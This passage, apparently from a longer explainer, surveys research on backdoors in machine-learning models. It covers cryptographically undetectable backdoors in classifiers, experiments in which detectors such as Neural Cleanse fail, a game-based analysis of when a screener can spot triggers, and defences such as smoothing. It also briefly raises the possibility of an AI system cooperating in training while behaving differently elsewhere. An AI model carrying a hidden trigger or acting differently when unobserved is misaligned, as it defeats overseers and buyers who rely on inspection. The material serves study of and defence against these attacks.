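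Undetectable backdoors undermine the third premise of the argument for broad vulnerability, that a search for adversarial perturbations will find the shortcut. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training method that always produces a perfectly robust classifier. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, every input to the resulting classifier has an adversarial version. No efficient test can reveal this weakness, because such a test would also distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one, and the backdoor is undetectable by assumption.

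### From simple networks to ordinary classifiers

Networks with one hidden layer and random weights are very different from the networks people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the full-access result to pretrained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish pure random noise from noise that varies more along one hidden direction involving only a few of the coordinates.

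They tested three trigger recovery methods, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of network and dataset. For each combination, they compared backdoored models with copies of the original model that had only random noise added to the weights. They measured each detector's "advantage", the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models it flags. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and the average was 0.12. With ten models of each kind, flipping a coin for each model would give an average advantage of about 0.18, so this result is consistent with no detection.

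The guarantee is weaker in practice because it only concerns telling a backdoored model from a noisy copy of the original, and honest suppliers don't usually add noise to their weights. An inspector with the original model might treat the noise itself as an anomaly signal. Choudhary and colleagues would call flagging a noisy copy a false alarm, because the copy behaves properly, but such false alarms would be rare if few honest models contained similar noise.

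Some of the backdoored models can also be detected by their lower accuracy. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the noisy copies averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored models 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the network's layers grow and doesn't guarantee anything at a particular size. For vision transformers on the same images, the difference was only 0.2 points.

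### When detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a version of the problem that gives the defender a better chance. The defender is a screener who sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function, which labels each input 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
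2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different label for the trigger, but disagrees with the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If an attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and nothing would show which one the attacker had altered.

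If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender should nearly always win. If it affects one input in a thousand, dε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing. Rare triggers are easier to detect in this game because such an exception looks strange next to everything else the function does.

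The defender wins by predicting the suspicious input's label from the function's labels on other inputs. When ε is one in a million, each prediction uses up to 200,000 random examples, so the chance that any of them falls where the backdoor changed the label is at most 20%. The defender repeats the prediction with new examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual label for the suspicious input, that input is probably the trigger.

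This strategy is too slow for practical use, but Christiano and colleagues also prove that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn functions of that kind from examples. Results from TrojAI suggest that a related idea can help when inspecting whole models. Reese and colleagues report that one of the most successful methods for cases with little data trained "student" models to copy the suspect model, then looked for differences between the students and the original.

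Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and answers at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a trillion reaches the end of a given branch that is 40 questions long. In a tree with 1,000 branches, the chance that a random input needs 40 or more questions is therefore less than one in a billion. The defender can spot such an input by running the tree once, and should find it very suspicious.

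Christiano and colleagues also prove a result for more general programs, logical circuits of moderate size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient detection strategy does meaningfully better than guessing on these circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. This result is stronger than showing that a defender can't recover the trigger, because even a defender who is shown the trigger may not recognise it.

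### What attackers can build and what poisoning produces

These theorems show what a capable attacker could build, but ordinary data poisoning may not produce anything like it. Someone who adds a few hundred examples to a public dataset doesn't choose the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning probably leaves detectable traces, because earlier statistical methods can find them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although a trained network could still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

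They are interested in whether an AI system could learn to cooperate in training and behave differently elsewhere. No attacker plants a random trigger in that case, so their positive results may not apply. But developers can examine the whole training process, which may reveal more than the finished model does.

The distinction is less reassuring to someone who buys a model from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier controls the weights. The buyer could demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Ordinary poisoning, which needs no cryptography, can also escape today's detectors, as the emotional and length triggers show. A new method could catch those backdoors, but the theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every backdoor a supplier could build.

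A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one way to do this, a simpler relative of denoised smoothing that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same answer, so a small trigger stops working. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can design a trigger large enough to still work.
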